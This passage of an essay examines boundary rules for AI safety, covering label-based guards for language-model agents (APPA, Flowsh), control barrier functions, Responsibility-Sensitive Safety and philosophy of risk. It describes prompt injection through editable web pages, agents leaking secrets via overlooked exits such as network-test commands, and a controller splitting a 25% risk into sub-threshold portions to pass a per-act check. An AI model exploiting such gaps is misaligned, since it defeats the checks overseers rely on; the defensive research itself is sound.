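In an ordinary program, an engineer can often work out which inputs affect which outputs. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) explains why this is much harder with a language model. The model processes everything it reads as a single stream, and any word of its answer may depend on any part of that stream. For now, the only safe assumption is that the answer carries the labels of all the inputs. Eventually every piece of data carries every label, so a guard can no longer use the labels to tell one piece from another.

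One suggested remedy is to remove an input, run the model again, and measure how much its actions change. Labels were meant to avoid such comparisons between runs, but rerunning a language model is much easier than rerunning a stretch of history. Costa and colleagues mention a related method that finds the inputs that influenced an answer and generates a new answer from those inputs alone, so that the new answer can have a less restrictive label.

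Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, prove that under the usual rules for combining labels, an agent's permissions can only shrink. With five possible readers and two levels of trust, the label on the agent's working memory can tighten at most six times before it reaches the strictest level. Further reading cannot restore a lost permission, so an agent can get stuck before it finishes its work.

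APPA is a system for getting such agents moving again. When it blocks an action, it gives the agent a list of possible remedies:

- completing a step that the rules require first, such as getting a review;
- getting a person or an automated authority to approve that exact action once;
- passing the data through a trusted program that removes the secrets or establishes a missing label;
- reading the risky material in a temporary copy of the agent.

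The temporary copy starts with the same labels as the original, so an agent can't use it to shed restrictions. In one example, a support agent needs information from a public web page that anyone can edit. Its copy reads the page and fills in a form with a ticket number, a severity level and the name of a component. APPA checks that the form has the right structure, passes it to the original agent, and discards everything else the copy read. A malicious page could still make the copy report the wrong severity, because APPA checks only the form's structure.

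Kravchenko and colleagues tested the system on 20 kinds of corporate task, running each one several times. An agent based on the model GPT-5.6 Luna completed 88% of them, and no attack succeeded. Without the list of remedies, it completed 35%, and without the temporary copies, it completed 56.5%. Every attack failed in both cases. Most of the system's usefulness therefore comes from its exceptions. Somebody has to decide beforehand which exceptions are acceptable, for instance whether a form with three fields is safe to trust. This requires some of the judgment that labels had seemed to make unnecessary.

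APPA also makes a small forecast, one step ahead. One of the test tools reads a confidential ledger and emails it out of the company in a single call. Before the tool runs, the agent's working memory contains nothing confidential, so a guard that compared only the current labels would allow the call. APPA instead calculates what the label will be after the call, using a declaration written in advance of what the tool reads. Kravchenko and colleagues assume that such declarations are accurate. If this one omitted the ledger, APPA would detect the mistake only after the email had been sent.

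### Running the action before allowing it

Nobody can write a useful declaration for every shell command. An agent can use the shell, a text interface, to start almost any program on a computer, and a short command can download a script and run it immediately. Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026) argue in *FLOWSH* that nobody can reliably predict what a shell command will do. Their system runs the command and monitors the effects.

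Flowsh runs the command in an isolated environment. It records which files the command opens and which websites it contacts, and combines their labels. The command's file changes go into a separate layer, leaving the originals untouched. When the command finishes, Flowsh compares the combined label with the rules, then applies the changes, discards them, or asks for approval.

For files, Flowsh replaces the forecast with a trial run. A trial run doesn't work for messages, because nobody can take back data that another computer has received. Flowsh therefore checks each network request before it goes out. This includes requests to read a web page, because a program can hide data in the address it asks for.

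The records are coarse, which causes false alarms. If a command opens a file for reading, Flowsh records it as having read the whole file. If a command writes a public note and then opens a secret document, Flowsh labels the note secret, even though the command finished writing it before opening the document. A more precise record would require tracking data inside each program, which takes more engineering and can slow the program down.

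Kim and colleagues ran GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 office tasks, three times each, with nobody available to approve exceptions. The agent completed 59% of the runs with Flowsh, compared with 94% for an agent with no restrictions. In separate attack runs, Flowsh blocked all 40 attacks that reached the agent, while every attack on the unrestricted agent succeeded.

The agent with Flowsh completed all 24 runs that didn't mix untrusted data with confidential data, but only 6 of the 27 that did. Much ordinary office work, such as answering a stranger's question from company records, requires mixing the two. The agent completed 88% of all runs when Flowsh could ask a simulated person for approval, which it did about once per completed task. The simulated person never made a mistake, but real people may approve less carefully.

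Monitoring also slows commands down, with a single command taking 0.4 to 1 second under Flowsh, compared with less than 0.1 seconds without restrictions. A three-day groundwater forecast would probably take far longer, so flow tracking is still a quick check wherever it works.

### Guarding the valve

Flow tracking works only if nothing can get around the guard, a requirement that security engineers call complete mediation. The designers must therefore know every exit. Schneider notes that a rule against sending messages requires a list of all the ways to send one, including some "buried deep within the bowels" of the system. AI agents have leaked secrets through exits their designers overlooked, such as a command for testing a network connection. Flowsh closes some exits by ending every program that a command leaves running and by not supporting some kinds of network traffic, so a few legitimate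 tasks fail.

A factory can meet this requirement inside its own pipes. Solvent moves only where a pipe carries it, and engineers can put a meter on each pipe. Solvent is also easier to account for than data, because it can't be copied. If 100 litres went into the pipes and the meters account for only 97, 3 litres have gone somewhere else, even if nobody knows how. Engineers could also line the floor so that every spill runs to a single drain with a sensor and a gate. As long as the lining and the gate worked, the controller could open the valve without a model of the groundwater.

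If the floor is unlined, solvent can enter the soil anywhere, so there is no exit at which to put a guard. The family could install a sensor in the well, and solvent there is a breach that shows in a single run, as Schneider requires. But once the sensor detects solvent, stopping the controller won't stop the pollution. Schneider describes a similar problem with a rule that no user may wait longer than a certain number of seconds, since stopping a program doesn't stop time from passing.

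Basin (2012) refines Schneider's theory by separating the actions that a guard can prevent from those it can only observe. The controller can prevent the valve from opening but can only observe solvent arriving at the well, so the check has to happen at the valve, while the water is still clean. A trial run like Flowsh's isn't possible either, because there is no copy of the ground in which to let the solvent spread and then discard the result. The closest substitute is to simulate the spread with a world model, which is a forecast.

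Some crossings also involve nothing that a guard could label. If a landowner's dam cuts off a neighbour's stream, the harm comes from water not arriving, so a guard on the neighbour's boundary would have nothing to inspect.

For the solvent, the controller can still avoid a forecast with the stricter rule of never releasing any onto unlined ground. With the odds invented earlier, solvent in the soil has a 25% chance of ever reaching the well, so three in four of the releases this rule blocks would not have harmed the family. Most people would probably accept that many false alarms to keep solvent out of drinking water. But if the controller applied the same rule to everything that leaves the factory, including rainwater, warm air and noise, the factory would have to close.

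## Can the forecasting be done once, in advance?

A factory that released nothing would have to close, and a car that never moved towards anybody would have to stay parked. Drivers follow a less strict rule that depends on their speed and their distance from other people. They can apply it by looking only at the present, even though the rule is based on a forecast.

Suppose a vehicle is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) towards a person standing in the road. Its brakes can slow it by 5 metres per second every second, so it needs 4 seconds to stop. Its average speed while braking is 10 metres per second, so it travels 40 metres in that time. If the controller takes half a second to react, the vehicle travels 10 metres before it starts braking and needs 50 metres in total.

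A contact test that runs ten times a second and looks one step ahead would still let the vehicle continue when it is 10 metres from the person, because the vehicle will move only 2 metres in the next step. By then, even full braking can't prevent the collision, and the vehicle would hit the person at about 17 metres per second. A test that looked a whole second ahead would first detect the collision at 20 metres, which is also too late.

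The controller could simulate the next few seconds every time it runs the check. But the simulation always gives the same answer for the same speed and distance, so an engineer can solve the problem once for all of them. A vehicle with speed $v$ and braking $b$ stops after $v/b$ seconds at an average speed of $v/2$. If $d$ is the distance to the person, the rule is

$$d \ge \frac{v^2}{2b}.$$

If there is a reaction time, the engineer adds the distance the vehicle covers before braking starts. The controller can then do simple arithmetic on the current speed and distance. The formula already contains the forecast, since $v^2/2b$ is how far the vehicle will travel once braking starts, so the controller doesn't have to simulate anything.

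### States with a way out

The combinations of speed and distance that satisfy this rule form a safe set. *On the Properties of Optimal-Decay Control Barrier Functions* (2025) defines a set of permitted states as safe if, starting from any of them, some choice of controls keeps the system in the set forever. The set of all states in which the vehicle isn't touching the person is not safe in this sense, because it includes being 10 metres away at full speed, when braking can no longer prevent a collision.

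To use a safe set, the controller checks where its next step would end. At 41 metres, another tenth of a second at full speed would bring the vehicle to 39 metres, which is too close for that speed, so the controller brakes instead. Braking keeps the vehicle inside the set, where it will always have a safe option at the next step. If the set was computed correctly, checking one step ahead each time prevents crossings however far in the future they would occur, including one on the third day that a two-day forecast would miss.

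### The barrier condition

Engineers often describe a safe set with a control barrier function, a formula $h$ that is zero or more inside the set and negative outside it. For the vehicle, $h = d - v^2/2b$, which is the distance that would be left if it braked as hard as it could from now on. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, trace the idea to the 1940s, when Nagumo proved that a system stays inside a set if $h$ never falls at the set's edge. The modern condition applies everywhere in the set:

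$$\sup_{u \in U}\big[L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)\,u\big] \ge -\alpha(h(x)).$$

$x$ is the current state and $u$ is a control chosen from the available controls $U$. $L_f h$ is how fast $h$ would change if the controller did nothing, and $L_g h\,u$ is the change due to the control. "Sup" means the largest value that any available control can achieve. On the right, $\alpha$ is an increasing function that is zero when $h$ is zero, so $h$ can fall quickly when the state is far from the edge, more slowly as it gets closer, and not at all at the edge.

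If $u$ is the vehicle's acceleration, then $L_f h = -v$, because coasting reduces the remaining distance, and $L_g h\,u = -(v/b)u$, because speeding up lengthens the stopping distance. Under full braking the two terms cancel, so $h$ stays constant and the condition holds anywhere in the safe set. With $\alpha(h) = h$, the condition gives the following limits at 20 metres per second.

| Distance to the person | $h$ | What the vehicle may do |
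|---|---|---|
| 80 m | 40 m | Accelerate by up to 5 m/s² |
| 60 m | 20 m | Hold its speed |
| 50 m | 10 m | Brake by at least 2.5 m/s² |
| 40 m | 0 m | Brake fully, at 5 m/s² |
| 10 m | −30 m | Nothing: it would need 12.5 m/s² |

A controller can use these limits to filter the commands of a separate driving program. If the condition allows the acceleration the program commands, the controller applies it. Otherwise, the controller applies the closest acceleration the condition allows. At 50 metres, if the program commanded a constant speed, the controller would brake gently instead. These calculations ignore the reaction time, which would move each limit 10 metres further out.

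Ames and colleagues also give a recipe for building a barrier function. The designer picks an emergency manoeuvre, such as hard braking or a swerve, and a measure of how far the system is from trouble. The value of $h$ in any state is the lowest that this measure would ever reach if the manoeuvre started now:

$$h(x) = \inf_{\tau \ge 0}\; \rho\big(\phi_\beta(\tau, x)\big).$$

The manoeuvre is $\beta$, $\phi_\beta(\tau, x)$ is the state it leads to after time $\tau$, and $\rho$ measures distance from trouble. If the manoeuvre is hard braking and $\rho$ is the distance to the person, the formula again gives $d - v^2/2b$. The formula is explicitly a forecast over all future time. An engineer can work it out with pen and paper for a braking car, but most systems require simulation. Ames and colleagues warn that this gets difficult as the number of variables grows, because the controller also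 needs the rate at which $h$ changes with each of them.

The formula holds only for the situation its designer had in mind. Ames and colleagues describe a barrier for cruise control that keeps a fixed time gap to the car in front. At 20 metres per second, a two-second gap is 40 metres, which happens to be the car's stopping distance. At 30 metres per second, the gap is 60 metres but the car needs 90 to stop, so a car following this rule would kill a person standing in the road.

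### Working backwards from the collision

Reachability analysis finds a safe set without anyone having to guess an emergency manoeuvre. A computer starts with the states in which the crossing has happened and works backwards to find every state from which the controller cannot prevent it. The remaining states form the safe set. For the vehicle, this method would find the same line at $v^2/2b$.

The best-known version, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, treats the problem as a game. The controller tries to keep the system out of unsafe states, while an opponent controls everything the controller can't and tries to force the system into one. The designer only has to specify what the opponent can do, without predicting what it is likely to do. If the person can walk towards the vehicle at up to 2 metres per second, they could cover 8 metres in the 4 seconds it takes to stop, so the safe distance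 grows to 48 metres.

The computation also has a time horizon, and if it is too short, the result can be wrong. In one second of hard braking, the vehicle travels 17.5 metres. A computation that worked back only one second from the collision would therefore classify 30 metres as safe, although the vehicle needs 40 to stop. *Cooptimizing Safety and Performance Using Safety Value-Constrained Model Predictive Control* (2026) avoids this by using a result that no longer changes as the horizon gets longer.

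Without a time horizon, however, no distance would be safe, because the person treated as an imaginary opponent could walk into the vehicle after it had stopped. Somebody therefore has to decide which collisions count against the controller.

### A rule for traffic

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, proposed an answer in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They call an action absolutely safe if no accident can ever follow it, and point out that a car surrounded by others on a motorway has no such action. Forbidding that situation would mean "staying in the parking lot". Their alternative, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), requires a self-driving car never to cause an accident and to make up for reasonable mistakes by others. They based it on the duty of care in tort law, which also underlies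 negligence.

RSS turns five common-sense rules into formulas. They include not hitting anyone from behind, not cutting in recklessly, and being careful where visibility is limited. For a car following another in the same lane, the minimum gap is

$$d_{\min} = \left[v_r\rho + \tfrac12 a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho a)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}\right]_+ .$$

The rear car has speed $v_r$ and response time $\rho$, during which it might accelerate at up to $a$ before braking at $b_{\min}$ or harder. The front car has speed $v_f$ and, by assumption, never brakes harder than $b_{\max}$. The plus sign on the bracket means that negative results are replaced with zero. If the obstacle is stationary, $v_f$ is zero, and the vehicle from the earlier example needs 50 metres if it doesn't accelerate while responding, or about 54 if it might accelerate at 2 metres per second squared.

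If the obstacle is instead another car, also travelling at 20 metres per second, the gap depends heavily on what the designer assumes about its driver.

| Hardest braking assumed of the car ahead | Required gap |
|---|---|
| 5 m/s² | 10 m |
| 8 m/s² | 25 m |
| 10 m/s² | 30 m |
| No limit | 50 m |

Suppose the designer assumes that the car ahead will brake at no more than 8 m/s², and it brakes at 10. The car behind will hit it at about 7 metres per second despite having obeyed the rule. Assuming no limit would prevent this, but cars would then have to treat everything in front of them as stationary, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that normal traffic couldn't flow. They want regulators to set the numbers. Regulators would have to weigh collisions against traffic jams, which is some of the valuation that a boundary rule was supposed to avoid, though they would do it only once for everybody.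 *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), which translates RSS into a logic of obligations and permissions, likewise treats the line between assertive and aggressive driving as a social one.

The rule also keeps the calculation small by dealing with other cars one at a time. Each car ahead sets a limit on the vehicle's acceleration, and the controller applies the lowest limit, so it never has to consider how the other cars might react to each other. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show that this advantage would be lost if cars also had to speed up slightly when someone approached fast from behind. A car could then have to accelerate and brake at once, and the controller would need to consider all the vehicles together.

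Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted to rule out what they call butterfly effects, in which an innocent-looking action leads much later to an accident that is the car's own fault. Their proof works like the step-by-step argument for safe sets. A collision can happen only after the gap has become too small, and a car that responds properly whenever the gap is too small will stop in time or restore it. If every driver keeps to the assumptions, there are no collisions. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) later checked the part about following distance with a theorem prover, a program that verifies each step of a proof, and turned the verified rule into code for driving simulations.

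A proof like this can replace an enormous amount of testing. Human drivers in the United States have about one fatal accident per million hours. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want self-driving cars to be a thousand times safer, and calculate that showing this statistically would take about 30 billion miles of driving. Engineers would have to repeat that driving whenever they changed the planning software. But the proof covers only the car's decisions, so if a sensor fails to detect the person, the car will apply the formula as if the road were empty.

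Some forecasting also remains while the car is driving. If another driver breaks the rules, the RSS car must look for an evasive manoeuvre that doesn't cause a different accident. To find one, it predicts that the other car will keep its present acceleration. This very simple forecast may be wrong if the other driver has just noticed the danger.

Mobileye's *AV Safety* page still listed RSS in 2026. It also reported that in May TÜV SÜD, a German testing company, had certified Mobileye's safety approach for cars that drive themselves without a person ready to take over. The certificate covers the company's whole safety management system, so it doesn't show how many collisions the formula prevents.

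### What the advance work costs

The vehicle's state consists of two numbers, speed and distance. With 100 values for each, a computer would have to classify 10,000 states. Each additional number multiplies that count by 100, so a system with six numbers has a trillion states. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) estimates that storing one value per state would take several terabytes. A robot arm with six joints needs twelve numbers, a position and a speed for each joint, which gives $10^{24}$ states. The computer also has to search the available controls for each state.

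Engineers have known about this problem for decades. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017) said that it made the direct method intractable in most cases, and *Cooptimizing Safety and Performance* still puts the practical limit for grids at about six dimensions, one for each of these numbers.

The factory's groundwater is far beyond that limit. If engineers divided the ground into a 10 by 10 by 10 grid and recorded the amount of solvent in each cell, they would have 1,000 dimensions. They could probably find a much simpler description, but they would have to show that it included the crack in the clay.

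### Learning the safe set

Many researchers now train a neural network to estimate how safe a state is, instead of filling in a grid. The network can handle more dimensions, but it makes mistakes. *λ-Reachability* (2026) explains that training usually enforces the barrier condition only at sampled states, so somebody still has to verify the states in between.

*Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) does this by dividing the whole range of states into small regions. For each region, the method calculates upper and lower bounds on the network and on the system's motion. If the barrier condition holds even at the worst values within these bounds, it holds throughout the region. If the bounds don't show whether the condition holds, the method splits the region and tries again.

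They certified all six test systems completely, and took less than two seconds on one that had taken an older solver more than ten minutes. But the systems had only two to four dimensions, and the hardest took 36 minutes on a modest desktop computer and required three million regions. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) moves verification into training, so a network is valid as soon as training succeeds.

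For larger systems, researchers mostly have to accept some errors. If a network marks a safe state as dangerous, the vehicle brakes unnecessarily, but the opposite error can kill somebody. An earlier method, DeepReach, penalises both errors equally. In *ConDR*, Givens, Johnson and colleagues (2026) train the network to err towards caution by a chosen margin, then use it as a filter that takes over the steering when a collision otherwise looks unavoidable. The table shows how often simulated vehicles collided when they started at a distance from danger that nobody had confirmed was safe.

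| System | Dimensions | No filter | DeepReach | ConDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two aircraft, relative positions | 3 | 26.5% | 8.3% | 4.7% |
| Two aircraft, absolute positions | 6 | 18.2% | 11.8% | 9.6% |
| Three cars | 9 | 15.5% | 12.6% | 4.2% |
| Drone with four rotors | 13 | 8.5% | 8.1% | 5.2% |

ConDR had fewer collisions throughout. It took over about as often as DeepReach except with the drone, where it did so in 1.4% of time steps instead of 0.6%. Some of the collisions may have been unavoidable from the start, but nobody can compute the true safe set for the three cars or the drone to check. For the aircraft, Givens and colleagues also ran tests from starting points they knew were safe, where a perfect safe set would have prevented every collision. Against an opponent that chased the other aircraft, ConDR had no collisions in the three-dimensional version and a collision rate of 2.1%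 in the six-dimensional one. Against an opponent trained to cause collisions, the six-dimensional rate was 7.8%.

*Contract2Reach* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares four methods on an artificial system with up to 40 dimensions, whose special structure makes it possible to calculate the true safe set. Depending on the method, between 0.25% and 6.6% of the states classified as safe were unsafe. The method with the lowest figure drew no boundary between safe and unsafe states on 9% of the two-dimensional slices that Lee and colleagues inspected. This barely affected its average because the slices are such a tiny part of a 40-dimensional space. Lee and colleagues' own method drew a boundary on every slice, though 3% of the states it classified as safe were unsafe.

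Errors near the boundary matter most because the controller has to act there. A one-metre error in the network's estimate of the vehicle's stopping distance would do no harm with the person 200 metres away, but at 40 metres it could make the vehicle brake too late.

*Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) describes the filter with the largest input in this work, a learned filter for model racing cars that takes in more than 16,000 numbers. It worked in real time on tracks it hadn't been trained on and then on a physical car. Those numbers describe what the car senses from its own position, and the car's motion is much simpler than its sensor input. The result therefore doesn't show that anyone could compute a safe set for a system with 16,000 independent parts.

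### When the model is wrong

A safe set protects people only if the world behaves like the model used to compute it. Suppose the road is wet and the vehicle can brake at only 4 metres per second squared. It now needs 50 metres to stop, but it still uses the same formula and starts braking at 40 metres. It would hit the person at about 9 metres per second, even though the check worked as designed.

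Designers can allow for errors of a known size. If they assume the weaker brakes everywhere, the vehicle will be safe on wet roads and will keep 10 metres more distance than it needs on dry ones. Givens and colleagues tested this kind of margin by making the pursuing aircraft faster and the other aircraft slower than the model assumed. Collision rates stayed about the same until the error in the speeds was roughly as large as the margin, and then rose.

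Nobody has a model of markets, ecosystems or minds with a known margin of error. Economists and ecologists build useful models, but they can't put a firm limit on what an economy or a food web will do next, as an engineer can on how hard a car will brake. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that even for the narrow case of how people drive, validating a simulator is harder than building a safe self-driving car. They point out that a simulator may predict accidents accurately for one driving program but fail for another that confuses human drivers by doing something odd, because nobody had seen how drivers react to it. An AI that talks to people could surprise them in many more ways than a car can.

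RSS avoids the problem by assuming limits on how other cars can move, without predicting what their drivers will think. That works because bodies and vehicles have top speeds. It is hard to say what the equivalent limit would be for a message that changes someone's mind. There may also be no equivalent of braking. A safe set contains only states from which the controller can still prevent the crossing, and once a person has read a message or solvent has entered the soil, the controller may have no way to prevent it.

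### Has the forecast gone away?

On one reading of the braking rule, the check is easy only because an engineer has already predicted how the vehicle would move. If the engineer was wrong about the brakes, every check made with their formula would be wrong too. On this reading, boundary checks still depend on forecasts as much as before, but the forecasting happens earlier.

The other reading is that the designers wanted a fast decision and got one. A vehicle approaching a person has no time for a long simulation, and the person is no less safe if the engineer did the calculations in advance. This seems good enough for cars, but using a boundary rule this way doesn't remove the need for a world model.

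Consequence scoring can be prepared in advance too. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also give their car a learned function that rates the long-term quality of each driving decision, which the car can use while driving, much as it uses the safety formula. The boundary rule has the advantage of being simple enough to prove correct, since two cars and a few limits on their motion are much easier to analyse than everything that makes a journey good.

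Forecasting in advance saves more work the more often people can reuse the result. The same braking formula applies to every car with those brakes, many times a second, whereas Dalrymple's proposal for safe AI requires verifying each new plan. For the factory, engineers could study the ground, work out how much solvent they could still pump back out before it reached the well, and give the controller a simple limit on how far to open the valve. They would need the full groundwater forecast to set that limit, which would apply to only one valve at one site.

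## What happens to a boundary rule when almost every act might cross a boundary?

Suppose the engineers finish studying the groundwater and give the controller a limit that leaves a one-in-a-million chance of solvent reaching the family's well. A rule against violating boundaries doesn't settle whether the controller may open the valve. If that chance is enough to forbid opening it, it is hard to think of anything the controller may do, because almost every act has some tiny chance of crossing somebody's boundary.

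Philosophers who study rights ran into this problem decades ago. Robert Nozick treated rights as side constraints, which limit what anyone may do to a person however much good would come of it. A boundary rule for an AI has the same form. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, Nozick thought it wrong to kill one person even if nothing else would stop a murderer from killing three others.

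In chapter 4 of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick asked what to do about acts that only risk crossing a boundary. One option is to permit them if the expected harm (its size multiplied by its probability) is below a fixed value. Sobel's *Self-Ownership and the Conflation Problem* quotes Nozick's reason for rejecting this. The natural-rights tradition holds that stealing even a penny or a pin violates the owner's rights, so it sets no minimum for harms that are certain. Nozick found it hard to see a principled way to set one for harms that are only possible.

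In *Locke, Stock, and Peril*, Railton (1985) applied the problem to pollution. He argued that the strict property rights that John Locke's followers defend would restrict pollution so severely that people would lose much of the freedom Lockeans want to protect, even though people usually associate such rights with leaving businesses alone. He also thought that Lockean theories might be too lax about risks that never lead to damage.

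Sobel (2012), in *Backing Away from Libertarian Self-Ownership*, imagines a pollutant that comes from cars, lawnmowers and the manufacture of toasters. Its only effect is to make people's skin itch once a year, but it lands on their skin without their permission. If every such crossing takes as much good to justify as taking somebody's kidney, hardly anyone may drive a car or mow a lawn. A strict rule therefore forbids this certain but trivial crossing as well as the one in the solvent case, where the solvent is very unlikely to reach the well but would do serious harm if it did.

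### A million small risks

Suppose an act has a one-in-a-million chance of crossing each person's boundary, and the risks to different people are independent. If it affects a million people, the chance of at least one crossing is

$$1 - (1 - 0.000001)^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 1 - \frac{1}{e} \approx 63\%.$$

| People affected | Average number of crossings | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
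| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 5,000,000 | 5 | 99.3% |

A controller that checked each person separately would find a million negligible risks and miss the probable violation that a check of the whole population would find.

The 63% chance holds only if the risks are independent. If a single burst pipe would flood either all million basements or none of them, the chance of at least one crossing is only one in a million, though the average number of crossings is still one. To calculate the chance of a violation, the controller has to predict how the risks are connected as well as how large each one is. Its designers also have to decide whether a tiny chance of a million floods is better or worse than a much larger chance of one or two.

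### Forbidding every risk

The strictest rule forbids any act that might violate a boundary. The controller would only have to establish whether a violation was possible, without estimating its probability. But a violation is nearly always possible. In Sobel's examples, the rule would forbid flying a plane with a one-in-a-trillion chance of crashing onto a particular person, and throwing a stick for a dog, because the stick might hit somebody out of sight. Nozick rejected such a ban because it "would ill fit a picture of a free society".

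Some philosophers accept much of this strictness. Sobel reports that Peter Vallentyne, who calls himself a reluctant absolutist, thinks it unjust to injure one person slightly even to save millions of lives. A controller built on that view would never open the valve if there were any chance of a leak.

Sobel argues that if a risk violates someone's rights only when harm follows, it is hard to explain what is wrong with playing Russian roulette on someone who survives. Such a rule is also no use to a controller, which has to decide before the outcome is known.

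### Allowing small risks

Most designers would probably set a threshold, like the 1% limit in the earlier valve example. In *Doing and Allowing Harm to Future Generations*, Unruh (2020) gives a principled reason to permit small risks. A ban on all risk would forbid even careful cooking, which might cause a gas explosion, and so would deprive people of authority over their own bodies and belongings. Unruh concludes that people may impose a small risk if having to give up that type of act would burden them more seriously. This allows cooking but not dropping stones from a balcony for fun.

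This partly answers Nozick, though somebody still has to compare the risk with the burden. It also applies less directly to a controller, which has no body or belongings of its own, so the burden of a ban would have to fall on the people who rely on the factory.

McCarthy (1997), in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, shows that a threshold on the risk to each person can forbid one act while permitting a far more dangerous one. Smith wants to get rid of a noxious chemical cheaply. If he dumps it in a pond, his neighbour Bloggs will face a one-in-100,000 risk of death. If he pours it into a river, a million people will each face a one-in-a-million risk. A threshold between those two figures forbids using the pond and permits using the river. But using the river would kill one person on average, 100,000 times the average toll of using the pond, and if the risks are independent, there is a 63%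 chance that somebody dies.

McCarthy concludes that people have a right against even tiny risks, and that the rights of a million people add up to a stronger objection. He admits that it is notoriously unclear how rights add up.

A large risk can also be split over time. The solvent from the valve had a 25% chance of reaching the well. Suppose the controller releases it in 29 equal portions, each with the same independent chance of getting there. Each portion's chance is just under 1%, so a controller with a 1% limit for each act would approve all 29, and the family would still face a 25% risk. A controller that searches for plans that pass the check will find this one, even if it isn't trying to cheat.

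The obvious fix, a limit on the total risk over a year, requires the controller to predict what else it will need to do that year. Otherwise it may use up its allowance in January and have to refuse something important in June. A yearly limit for each factory also doesn't protect the family from the combined risk of many factories. If thirty of them each have a 1% chance of polluting the same well, the chance that at least one does is 26%. Whoever sets the limits would have to start from the well and work out who could pollute it.

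Every version of the threshold also requires probabilities, and the controller may need millions of simulated futures to estimate the small ones.

### Weighing risk against benefit

McCarthy's own solution is to deny that rights are absolute. Suppose someone will die without a small dose of a drug, and the only supply belongs to a neighbour who is away on holiday. Taking the dose is permissible, even though the neighbour has a right to it and is owed compensation afterwards. Taking it wouldn't be permissible if the neighbour needed the drug to survive, or if the taker wanted it only for a little pleasure. McCarthy follows the philosopher Judith Thomson in concluding that an act that infringes a right is permissible only if the good it does sufficiently outweighs the burden on the person who holds the right.

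He extends this to risk by multiplying each harm by its probability, so a one-in-ten chance of a ten-unit harm is as great a burden as a certain one-unit harm. Ordinary driving is convenient enough to justify the small risk it imposes. Speeding usually isn't justified, but it might be when a passenger is badly injured and needs a hospital. In normal circumstances, no benefit would justify exposing somebody to high levels of radiation without their consent.

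Sobel recommends a similar sliding scale to people who base rights on self-ownership. He insists that this isn't the same as maximising good outcomes, because the rule could still forbid harming one person by some amount to spare others five times as much. One way to write such a rule is to permit an act $a$ only if

$$B(a) \ge k \sum_i p_i h_i.$$

Here $B(a)$ is the benefit of the act, $p_i$ is the chance that it crosses person $i$'s boundary, $h_i$ is how bad that would be, and $k$ is the extra weight given to crossings. In the earlier example, the batch was worth 20 points and the expected harm was 12.5 points if the well took ten days to clear. With $k = 10$, the batch would have to be worth 125 points, so the controller keeps the valve shut. If a better floor cut the risk from 25% to 1%, the batch would have to be worth only 5 points, and the controller could open the valve.

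With $k = 1$, the controller would open the valve even at a 25% risk, so the extra weight does protect the family. But the designers now have to supply most of what a boundary rule was meant to make unnecessary, including the value of the batch, how bad the water is, and how to weigh one against the other. The only thing the controller doesn't have to do is search for the best available act.

It is also hard to settle how bad a crossing is. Sobel argues that using an objective measure means abandoning the idea of self-ownership, because it ignores the owner's view. If the measure instead depends on how much each owner minds, people who mind less get less protection. The controller would also have to find out what everyone prefers, which respecting boundaries was supposed to make unnecessary.

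Some judgments don't fit this scale. In an example McCarthy discusses, a man's Sunday drive gives Jones, who lives near the road, a one-in-a-million risk of death. The man would get equal pleasure from playing Russian roulette on Jones with a gun that has a million chambers. The risk and the benefit are the same, but many people object only to the Russian roulette. McCarthy suggests that they are responding to the man's intentions, and that a theory of rights can take these into account. A controller that perfectly forecast the consequences of both acts could still find no difference between them.

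### Paying for crossings

Nozick's main answer was compensation. On this view, which Sobel calls "cross and compensate", someone may cross a boundary without permission if they pay enough to leave the owner no worse off by the owner's own standards. Polluters could contribute to a fund that pays everyone who bears the risk. Nozick thought that when society permits pollution because its benefits outweigh its costs, the people who benefit should actually pay those who bear the costs. For instance, airline passengers would compensate people who live near the airport.

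McCarthy compares two ways to compensate someone for a risk. If someone faces a one-in-ten chance of losing $100, the person who imposed the risk could give them $10 immediately or promise to pay $100 only if the loss happens. Ignoring fear, and assuming the payer keeps the promise, both arrangements fully compensate for the risk. But for a one-in-10,000 risk, immediate payment would mean 10,000 times as many payments in the long run. It also requires knowing the probability. The promise does not, which McCarthy calls "a truly delightful feature".

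When money can repair the damage, a promise to compensate comes closer than anything else here to replacing the forecast. The controller could open the valve, and the factory would pay for bottled water and a clean-up if solvent reached the well. But McCarthy uses the promise to settle what people owe after an act, and whether the act was permissible still depends on the expected harm and benefit.

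Nobody can compensate a dead person, either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that when compensation is impossible, Nozick's view again forbids crossing without consent. So the controller has to predict whether the solvent would only spoil the water or might kill someone before anyone noticed it. It also has to know that the factory will be able to pay. An insurer could guarantee the money, but would probably make its own forecast to set the premium.

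Nozick had other worries about a general permission to cross boundaries as long as one pays compensation. If the payment only covers the victim's loss, the person who crosses keeps the whole gain, though Sobel points out that a higher payment would fix this. People might also live in fear of having their boundaries crossed, even if they knew they would be compensated. Nozick also wrote that such a system uses people as means. These worries are more serious if a rich and powerful AI is crossing the boundaries, because it could afford to cross a great many.

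### The paralysis argument

The one-in-a-million figures cover only the ways of causing harm that people have thought of. In *The Paralysis Argument*, MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) argue that the unforeseen effects of ordinary acts are far larger and, over a long enough time, almost certainly include deaths.

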